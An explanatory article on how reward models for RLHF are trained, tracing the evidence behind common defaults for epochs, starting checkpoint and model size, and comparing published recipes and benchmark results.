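# Epochs, starting checkpoint and size in reward model training: common defaults and the evidence for them

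## What a reward model is and how one is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score meant to track how good people would find the answer. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can pick the better of two replies. A reward model learns from a limited number of these comparisons and can then score any answer. A developer can then train a separate language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

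A reward model is nearly always a retrained language model, so its builder has to choose which language model to start from, how large it should be, and how many passes to make over the preference data.

### The pipeline

The first step is pretraining, in which a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large base model that received the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

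Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on example answers, so that it learns to reply. In the project that later work has copied most, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. This stage produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They called the models from the end of their pipeline InstructGPT.

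The developer then samples several answers to each of a new set of prompts and has people compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The labels are noisy, and these labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Many newer datasets replace the labeller with a language model. For *RewardBench 2*, for instance, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 270,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

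The developer trains the reward model on these pairs. There are two common ways to use the trained model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

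PPO needs a brake. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and read badly, which is what the literature calls over-optimization. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so that the quantity PPO maximizes for an answer y to a prompt x is

score(x, y) − β · log( P_policy(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

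where β sets the strength of the penalty. On average over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If tuning has made some answer a thousand times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14. PPO also uses a further network, the value function, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the reward model's weights, so a larger reward model meant a larger value function too.

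Some developers skip the reward model altogether and train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Replacing the output layer

A language model ends up with a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. Its output layer turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this output layer with a linear layer that has a single output. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the new layer has 4,096 weights and perhaps a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, plus the constant if there is one, to get the reward model's score.

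The layer usually takes as input the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at that position is computed from the whole prompt and answer.

The new layer has a few thousand weights. The rest of the network has billions, all carried over from the starting checkpoint, the saved model the developer began with. What the reward model can learn from preference pairs depends heavily on what that checkpoint already represents about text.

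Some reward models, called generative reward models, keep the language model's ordinary output layer and give their judgment as text, as when a developer prompts a chatbot to rate an answer from one to ten. From here on, "reward model" means the kind with a single-number output layer, unless otherwise noted.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The preference data contain no scores to use as training targets. They record only which of two answers somebody liked better. Training therefore needs a rule that connects a difference in scores to a preference. The standard rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each item i a positive strength p_i and puts the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j).

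A network's output can be negative, so one writes the strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score and can take any value. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is then

P = exp(r_chosen) / ( exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected) )

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_chosen) gives

P = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) ) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

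loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The reward model therefore gives a probability of 69% to the choice the labeller made, and the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every pair, which is a useful baseline for reading loss curves.

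This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Raw scores from different reward models are therefore not comparable, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs before PPO began so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The loss also never reaches zero. The pressure to widen the gap on a pair is 1 − P, which is 0.31 in the example and shrinks as the gap grows but never disappears. Even when the reward model ranks every training pair correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by widening the gaps.

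### Epochs, schedules and overfitting

The developer feeds the pairs to the network in batches and updates the weights after each batch. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. Ouyang and colleagues had 33,207 training prompts and put 64 of them, with all their pairs, in each batch, so an epoch took about 520 updates.

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and a schedule varies it over the run. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a typical schedule for its reward model. The rate rises to 0.00001 over the first 3% of training, then falls along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Ouyang and colleagues also used a cosine curve, ending at a tenth of the peak rate.

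Developers normally stretch the learning rate schedule to fit the planned length of the run, which complicates any comparison of one epoch with two. On a curve like that of Ouyang and colleagues, a one-epoch run finishes its pass at 10% of the peak learning rate, while a two-epoch run is still at 55% when it finishes its first pass. The checkpoint from the middle of the longer run therefore differs from the model that the shorter run would have produced.

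A network overfits when it learns the quirks of its training data along with the general pattern. The usual sign is that the loss on the training pairs keeps falling while the loss on pairs outside the training set begins to rise.

A developer also has to choose how much of the network to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 correction have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and it limits how far the network can move from its starting checkpoint. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward model trained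 for two epochs, with a LoRA correction to the SFT model and a new scoring layer trained in full. Results about epochs under full fine-tuning may not carry over to LoRA training of this kind.

### Four yardsticks

Held-out loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs the developer kept out of training. It measures the accuracy of the reward model's probabilities as well as its rankings. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes a well-calibrated reward model as one that accurately predicts the probability that a person prefers one output to another.

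Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so loss and accuracy can diverge. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on the preferences of labellers whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% on those of labellers whose comparisons were not. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

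Both of these use data from the same source as the training set, so they are weak evidence of how the model does on other kinds of prompt. Public benchmarks are used for those. The most widely used has been RewardBench, from 2024, in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing gets 50%. Malik and colleagues built its successor, RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus, meaning whether an answer stays on the question (495), and ties (102). Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so guessing gets 25%. Ties are questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and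 it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is an unweighted average over domains, so the 102 ties count as much as the 495 focus prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of that drop is expected from the format alone, because a model that got each pairwise comparison right 90% of the time, independently, would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time.

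The last measure of a reward model is the quality of the policy it helps to produce. This is what developers care about, but it takes by far the most compute to measure, because every reward model needs its own reinforcement learning run and an evaluation of the result. Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy can stand in for it. Accuracy predicted best-of-N performance rather well. When 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and performance on the downstream tasks was 0.87. Accuracy was a weaker guide for PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models on a policy that began with an average of 54.1 over nine tasks. One reward model with a benchmark score of 68.7 raised that average to 59.8, and another with a score of only 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Very bad reward models did produce bad policies, but above a modest level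 a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy. An experiment showing that a training choice raises accuracy therefore does not show that it produces a better policy.

### The three defaults

Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models "are not strongly established and depend on the area of application". Published recipes are nonetheless similar in their number of epochs, starting checkpoint and model size. Malik and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper among their sources for the standard practice on the first two.

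- **Epochs:** train for a single epoch, which Lambert calls the most common practice and explains as a way to avoid overfitting.
- **Starting checkpoint:** begin from the SFT model, usually the same one from which the policy begins.
- **Size:** set the reward model's size by a rule of thumb relative to the policy, most often that it can be a good deal smaller, as when Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters (weights) to train a policy of 175 billion.

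## Where the three defaults come from

All three defaults appear in the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, and later papers cite it for them, either directly or through other papers. Its general method came from earlier work. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the method to train language models to continue text in a given style, and in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train them to write summaries. The InstructGPT paper has a two-paragraph appendix on reward model training that covers all three choices and gives some reason for each.

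### The InstructGPT appendix

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch. They write that training was "quite sensitive" to this number and that "multiple epochs quickly overfit the model to the training data", with held-out loss getting obviously worse. The learning rate mattered much less, and changing it by up to 50% gave similar performance. The passage has no loss curve or figures for the overfitting, so it is unclear how far the loss rose or whether held-out accuracy also fell.

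In the same paper, held-out loss was a poor guide to how long to train the SFT models. By that measure they also began to overfit after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 because the extra epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. They then chose among the SFT models by reward model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did. They describe no similar check for the reward model itself, so the appendix doesn't show whether training it for two epochs would have produced a worse policy.

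The paper gives two accounts of the reward model's starting checkpoint. In the main text, the reward model starts from the SFT model. In the appendix, the final reward model starts from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including RACE, a reading comprehension test, and BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. These datasets mostly have short answers that are easy to check, and they look little like the labellers' examples of helpful replies. The appendix is more specific, and Ouyang and colleagues explain the choice there as "mostly for historical reasons", so the reward model behind InstructGPT probably did not start from the SFT model.

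The InstructGPT paper also reports similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. It again gives no numbers, but this suggests that the choice of starting checkpoint made little difference at 6 billion parameters on its data, which does not support a rule of starting from the SFT model. Malik and colleagues cite InstructGPT for that practice, but they can at most be citing the description in its main text.

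The appendix gives fuller reasons for the choice of size. OpenAI trained a single reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues write that reward models of 175 billion parameters had the potential to reach a lower held-out loss. However, these larger models trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for PPO's value function, and using them would have made PPO require much more compute. PPO, as OpenAI ran it, uses four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. With a policy of 175 billion parameters, the four networks total 700 billion parameters if all are the same size, but 362 billion if the reward model and value function have 6 billion each.

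Another reason they used the same reward model for every policy was that it made the effect of policy size easier to see. They report that in preliminary experiments the 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models", but they do not explain in the appendix how they measured this.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same size of reward model for all three policies. The largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model, the middle policy was the same size as its reward model, and the smallest had a reward model 4.6 times as large as itself. This design is commonly read as showing that a reward model can be much smaller than its policy, but that reading is based only on the largest policy.

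### How the one-epoch rule spread

By 2025, what began as a remark in an appendix was being treated as common knowledge. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia reward models that judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They trained it for one epoch because such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", and they cite two earlier papers for this.

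The first, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), credits the observation to Ouyang and colleagues, so to that extent the citation leads back to the InstructGPT appendix. But Zhu and colleagues also ran their own test. They relabelled a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic using a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose preferences they treated as the ground truth. Then they trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With the standard loss, these models began to overfit after one to two epochs.

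The paper's curves are real evidence, but they support a much narrower claim than "known to overfit". The largest reward model tested had 3 billion parameters, while Nvidia's has 70 billion. The labels came from a model rather than people. "One to two epochs" could include runs in which most of a second epoch did no harm. Even in this setting, the loss did not rise under a modified procedure that gradually replaces the original labels with the reward model's own probabilities.

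The second citation is to an earlier paper from the Nvidia group, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It introduced a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, with human ratings of each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The group trained the reward models in the paper's main text to predict these five ratings, using squared error rather than the Bradley–Terry loss. It trained them for two epochs and kept the checkpoints with the lowest held-out loss.

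The main text of *HelpSteer2* does not compare one epoch with two. When the group trained the same starting model on other people's data, they used two epochs for the first version of HelpSteer and one for each of two other datasets, to even out the amount of training across datasets of different sizes.

The closest thing to Bradley–Terry training in *HelpSteer2* is DPO, which the group ran for seven epochs on 7,221 preference pairs made from the ratings. DPO applies the same logistic loss to each pair, with a score that depends on how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. The group also tested a checkpoint every 25 updates, so the best one may have come well before the end. Still, *HelpSteer2* is a strange paper to cite for the claim that Bradley–Terry models overfit after one epoch.

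### Three epochs for the generative model

Wang and colleagues report in the same appendix that they trained their generative reward model for three epochs but limited the Bradley–Terry model to one. They don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the generative model learns by reinforcement learning. It writes eight judgements for each prompt, each with its reasoning, and training makes the more successful ones more probable. The model writes new judgements each time it returns to a prompt, so it has less fixed text to memorize.

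The extra epochs seem to have made no difference. The best checkpoint of the generative model came at step 170. If each step used 128 prompts, as the description of the batches suggests, the model had by then seen about 21,800 of the dataset's 33,000 prompts, or about two-thirds of the first epoch.

The one-epoch limit may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues also trained a faster model that answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and doesn't use the Bradley–Terry loss either. They still limited it to one epoch "for fair comparison" with the Bradley–Terry model. Its best checkpoint came at step 256, near the end of the epoch, which is about 258 steps on this dataset. A second epoch might have improved it further, and the only reason for not trying one was a belief about Bradley–Terry models.

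### Groups that checked for themselves

Other groups repeated the rule but departed from it when their own data gave them reason to. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF affects answer length, cites prior work for the finding that a single epoch is most effective for avoiding overfitting. But the researchers trained their own reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising. This took more than one epoch on some datasets, and most of the models were trained for one to two epochs. For one analysis, the researchers trained for five epochs and reported that accuracy still had not fallen significantly.

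*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trains reward models with LoRA for two epochs, based on the loss on a held-out 1% of the training data. That loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. For full fine-tuning, the paper goes back to one epoch, on the grounds that full fine-tuning is more prone to overfitting. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper shows the loss curve only for LoRA.

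Both of these studies measure when held-out performance stops improving, but a third casts some doubt on that measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes reward models of 44 million parameters, each trained for five epochs. Their held-out losses differed slightly, but the differences did not predict which reward models would lead to over-optimization. The one with the highest loss did not lead to it, while others with lower losses did. The reward models were tiny and the differences small, so this does not show that held-out loss is useless. But it does weaken the case for one epoch in the InstructGPT appendix, which rests entirely on held-out loss.

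*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from Cohere, gives the most alarming reason to train for only one epoch. According to the report, reward models tend to memorize their data, which causes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch. Cohere therefore split training into two stages with different data. The first was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with much smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. The passage gives no figures for the collapse. More detail would be useful because, if the word "collapse" is accurate, the problem was far worse than the mild overfitting other groups describe.

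Part of the disagreement may arise because the amount of training in an epoch varies between studies. One epoch was about 520 weight updates for Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT reward model, 359 for the 44-million-parameter reward models, and only about 56 for Nvidia's DPO run on the HelpSteer2 pairs. All seven epochs of the Nvidia run came to fewer updates than one epoch of InstructGPT's reward model. The datasets also differ in how many pairs they draw from each prompt and in how noisy the labels are. A group that trains for one epoch because InstructGPT did will not necessarily match its number of updates, pairs per prompt or label noise.

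### From the SFT model to a finished chat model

The rule about the starting checkpoint changed as it spread. In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts from the developer's own SFT model. Nvidia's recent scalar reward models start instead from Meta's finished "Instruct" chat models. Those models have gone through preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning, so a reward model that starts from one has already had some indirect exposure to human preferences.

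In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues start reward model training from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, did so. The group had chosen it there as the updated version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The evidence in that paper is one sentence about an "initial exploration" of several starting checkpoints. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did better than the base model of the same generation and the two base models from *HelpSteer2*, one of which has 340 billion parameters.

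This has a firmer basis than the one-epoch rule because the group compared the alternatives on the kind of model in question. It gave no scores for that comparison, but two of its published results give a rough idea of the difference. In June 2024 the group trained a reward model on the five HelpSteer2 ratings from the base model Llama 3 70B and scored 88.8 on RewardBench. In October it trained on the same ratings from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scored 92.4, slightly above the 92.0 it had reached with the 340-billion-parameter base model. The 3.6-point gain can't be attributed to the instruction-tuned start alone, because Llama 3.1 is also a newer generation than Llama 3 and the group searched again for the best learning rate.

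*HelpSteer3-Preference* also tried starting its generative reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without success. It concluded that a generative reward model needs to start from a model that already reasons before it answers, and switched to one with 49 billion parameters.

Separate evidence supports starting the policy, the model that writes the answers, from a fine-tuned model. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. PPO failed to raise the average reward on held-out prompts when they started from the base model, but did better than picking the best of 16 samples when they started from an instruction-tuned version. They present such results as a justification for the common practice of fine-tuning first. The experiment varied only the policy, so it doesn't show whether the reward model should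 also start from a fine-tuned model.

### Recipes side by side

The table compares these recipes. "Asserted" means the developers report a finding without showing the data for it. A dash means the recipe is listed for its other choices.

| Recipe | Epochs | Starting checkpoint | Reward model size | Policy size | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | 6B | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | Asserted for epochs, start and size |
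| *A Long Way to Go*, 2023 | 1–2 | – | – | – | Citation, then a stopping rule based on held-out accuracy |
| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023 | 5 | – | 44M | – | Loss curve shown |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | Overfitting after 1–2 | SFT model | 125M, 1B, 3B | 125M | Loss curves shown |
| *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, 2024 | 2 with LoRA, 1 with full fine-tuning | – | – | – | Loss curve shown for LoRA, asserted for full fine-tuning |
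| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | 2 | Base model | 70B | 70B | None in the main text for epochs |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024 | – | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70B | Asserted for start |
| *Command A*, 2025 | 1 in the first stage | – | – | – | Asserted for epochs |
| Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF*, 2025, Bradley–Terry model | 1 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 32B | Citation only |
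| Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF*, 2025, generative model | 3 | Qwen3-32B | 32B | 32B | None for epochs |

The sizes in the table do not follow a single rule. In 2024, the Nvidia group used a reward model of 70 billion parameters for a policy of the same size. In *RLBFF* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model of 70 billion parameters for a policy of 32 billion. Their generative reward model started from Qwen3-32B, the same checkpoint as the policy. They do not defend a ratio between reward model size and policy size, and seem to have taken the strongest open model that suited each job.

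One of InstructGPT's two practical objections to a large reward model also no longer applies to recipes like this one. The worry about stability concerned PPO's value function. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt with one another and uses no value function.

Running time is still an objection to large reward models, but it no longer depends mainly on size. Wang and colleagues report that their scalar reward models with 70 billion parameters judge an answer in less than a tenth of a second. The generative model has less than half as many parameters but takes more than ten seconds, because it writes out its reasoning first.

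## Choosing the starting checkpoint

Ouyang and colleagues reported that starting their reward model from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model made little difference. Two groups have since compared several starting checkpoints on newer models while holding the preference data fixed, and both found that accuracy differed by several points. They agree that a fine-tuned checkpoint is a better start than a base model, but disagree about whether the training stages after SFT make a checkpoint a worse start.

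### The candidates

The argument for starting from a base model is that it retains everything the network learned in pretraining, some of which later training could erase. But a base model is trained to continue text, while preference data consist of questions and replies. A reward model that starts from a base model therefore has to learn the format of a conversation from the same pairs that are supposed to teach it which reply is better, whereas one that starts from an SFT model has already learned the format.

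A checkpoint taken after DPO or reinforcement learning has also had some exposure to preferences, which should help. But this training may weaken other abilities that a reward model needs to judge answers.

A reward model that starts from another developer's chat model builds on post-training that few groups could afford to do themselves, though outsiders rarely know exactly what that training included.

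Finally, a developer can start from an earlier reward model, as Cohere did in its two-stage recipe. When the first dataset is large and cheap, such as pairs of forum answers with different numbers of votes, the first stage is called preference model pretraining. Developers hope the network will learn from the cheap data how to compare answers in general, and then need fewer expensive human comparisons. Neither of the two comparisons of starting checkpoints below includes this option.

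### Forty chat models

In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard started from a Llama 3 model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) examined what developers were losing by defaulting to Llama 3. They trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using two methods. In the first, they used Bradley–Terry training for one epoch on the HelpSteer2 preference pairs. In the second, which they call regression, they trained each model for two epochs to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings, then searched for the weights that best combine the five predictions into one score. They tried ten learning rates for each starting model and method.

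They sorted the starting checkpoints into three size groups and compared the best in each group with the Llama model in that group. They reported gains of 3% to 14%, which are percentage points according to the published scores. The largest gain came from Bradley–Terry training, where Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9 on RewardBench and Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6. This is hardly a fair comparison, since the Gemma model has more than twice as many parameters. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B beat a Llama model of almost the same size by nearly as much, 70.5 to 56.9. With regression instead of Bradley–Terry training, those two checkpoints were only 3.1 points apart.

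The Bradley–Terry scores warrant some caution because many are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A 10-billion-parameter Falcon model ranked third of the 40 starting checkpoints under regression, scoring 85.9, but was among the ten worst under Bradley–Terry training, scoring 57.7. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. The dataset has at most about 10,000 pairs, so at 64 pairs per batch an epoch is only about 150 updates. Some of the large gaps between checkpoints probably reflect how quickly each one adapts to a new output layer and loss, which would matter less with more data.

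Few developers can repeat a search that took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so the group also tried to predict good starting checkpoints from ordinary benchmarks. Across the 40 models, many of the 33 benchmarks they tried had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the final RewardBench score. But these correlations are of limited use for picking the best model, and the top models on any single benchmark overlapped rather poorly with the best starting checkpoints. A formula that combined parameter count with four benchmarks (two of coding, one of toxicity and one of instruction following) improved the overlap by 18% on average over the top five to ten. The group fitted the formula and measured the overlap on the same 40 models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

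### The stages of one model

Comparing stages of training requires checkpoints of the same model from each stage, which developers rarely publish. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Tülu 3 8B, which it built from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. It released checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

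Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from all three checkpoints, and so did Malik and colleagues for RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used only the Bradley–Terry loss, but on far more data. They trained on the 270,000 pairs that the institute had assembled for Tülu and the 80,000 pairs in Skywork, separately and combined. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Ahrabian and colleagues and the other three from Malik and colleagues.

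| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench 2, Tülu pairs | RewardBench 2, Skywork pairs | RewardBench 2, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | – | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.2 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
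| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | – | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Every fine-tuned starting checkpoint does better than the base model it came from. Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points in the first column and 3.3 in the last, though points on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, beats every Tülu checkpoint in four of the five columns. In the last column it leads the Tülu SFT start by 4.6 points, but more than half of that lead comes from the ties domain, where it scored 76.4 against 60.6. Scores on this small domain seem volatile. The Qwen Instruct start scored 62.4 on ties after training on the Tülu pairs, 56.0 after the Skywork pairs and 87.6 after both. Over the other five domains, Llama Instruct's lead over the Tülu SFT start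 shrinks to 2.4 points. So starting from a good commercial chat model does improve accuracy, but by less than the overall average suggests. However, when Malik and colleagues used the same Llama-based reward models in PPO on a Tülu policy, they did worse than Tülu-based ones.

### Whether the later stages hurt

The two groups' results differ on whether training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps. In the regression results of Ahrabian and colleagues, accuracy is 4.0 points lower with the final Tülu model than with the SFT checkpoint. They suggest that the later stages concentrate on human preferences and slightly degrade other abilities. With Malik and colleagues' combined data, accuracy is 0.5 points higher with the final model.

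The rise of 0.5 could easily be chance. Malik and colleagues list pairs of runs with identical settings that ended about a point apart, such as 60.0 and 59.1 for one recipe and 72.9 and 71.9 for another. Each of their scores in the table is also the best of several runs, and they did most of their early searching on the SFT checkpoint, which gave it more chances to score high by luck. I would call the three Tülu checkpoints tied in the last column. The drop of 4.0 is harder to attribute to chance, but it also compares only one selected reward model per starting checkpoint.

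Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups searched over learning rates. The choice of benchmark explains more. Malik and colleagues also tested some of their reward models on the original RewardBench, including two trained on the combined data, one starting from the SFT checkpoint and the other from the final Tülu model. The one that started from the final Tülu model was ahead by less than a point on RewardBench 2, but the one that started from the SFT checkpoint was ahead on the original RewardBench, by 85.9 to 83.7. That gap is about half the size of the one Ahrabian and colleagues found. The two runs also differ in learning rate and number of epochs, so the comparison is rough.

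The scores by domain support the same conclusion. In the regression results, nearly half of the drop comes from RewardBench's reasoning category, where 69% of the items concern code, and RewardBench 2 has no code domain. Most of the rest comes from a category of difficult chat questions. The nearest equivalent in RewardBench 2 is the focus domain, and there too the SFT start scored highest on the combined data, with 88.9 against 84.8 for the final model. The later checkpoints offset this with higher scores on factuality, mathematics and ties. With the Tülu pairs alone, however, the final model scored slightly higher than the SFT start on focus.

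The amount of preference data may matter as well. Starting from the SFT checkpoint beat starting from the final Tülu model by 4.0 and 3.3 points on the small HelpSteer2 data, by 1.5 on 80,000 pairs and by 1.0 on 270,000, but trailed it by 0.5 on 350,000. One would expect this order if preference training gradually overwrote the effects of the later stages. However, the data source also changes with the amount, and the benchmark changes after the first two figures.

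The DPO checkpoint fits the pattern less well. It trailed the SFT start by 0.7 points on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and by 1.5 on the 270,000 Tülu pairs. One possible reason is that the Allen Institute had already used the Tülu pairs to train the DPO checkpoint, so a reward model that starts from it and uses those pairs is training on them again.

To settle this, someone would have to train reward models from all three checkpoints on increasingly large subsets of one dataset, with several seeds for each, and score them on both benchmarks. Until then, a developer with only a few thousand pairs has some reason to prefer an SFT checkpoint to the later checkpoints trained from it. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, the choice seems to have little effect on accuracy.

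### What the start leaves behind

An average score can hide what a reward model inherits from its starting checkpoint, including ability in particular domains. After training on the same preference pairs, the reward model built on the Qwen base model scored 68.3 on the mathematics domain of RewardBench 2, while the one built on the Llama base model scored 61.2. The reward model built on the Instruct version of Qwen scored 71.6, higher than one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics, and training on preferences did not remove that advantage.

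The starting checkpoint can bias a reward model toward answers from its own model family. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then ranked the answers with their reward models. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tülu. The effect was slight, but it persisted when they compared only reward models trained on the same data.

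Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a difference closer to one in values. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary as an answer. They then looked up the scores for two groups of words from a list that psychologists use. One group concerns agency, the pursuit of one's own goals (success, skills), and the other concerns communion, or ties with other people (love, friends).

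Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with averages 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five for communion and none for agency in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 for communion and 2.3 for agency in the Llama-based models.

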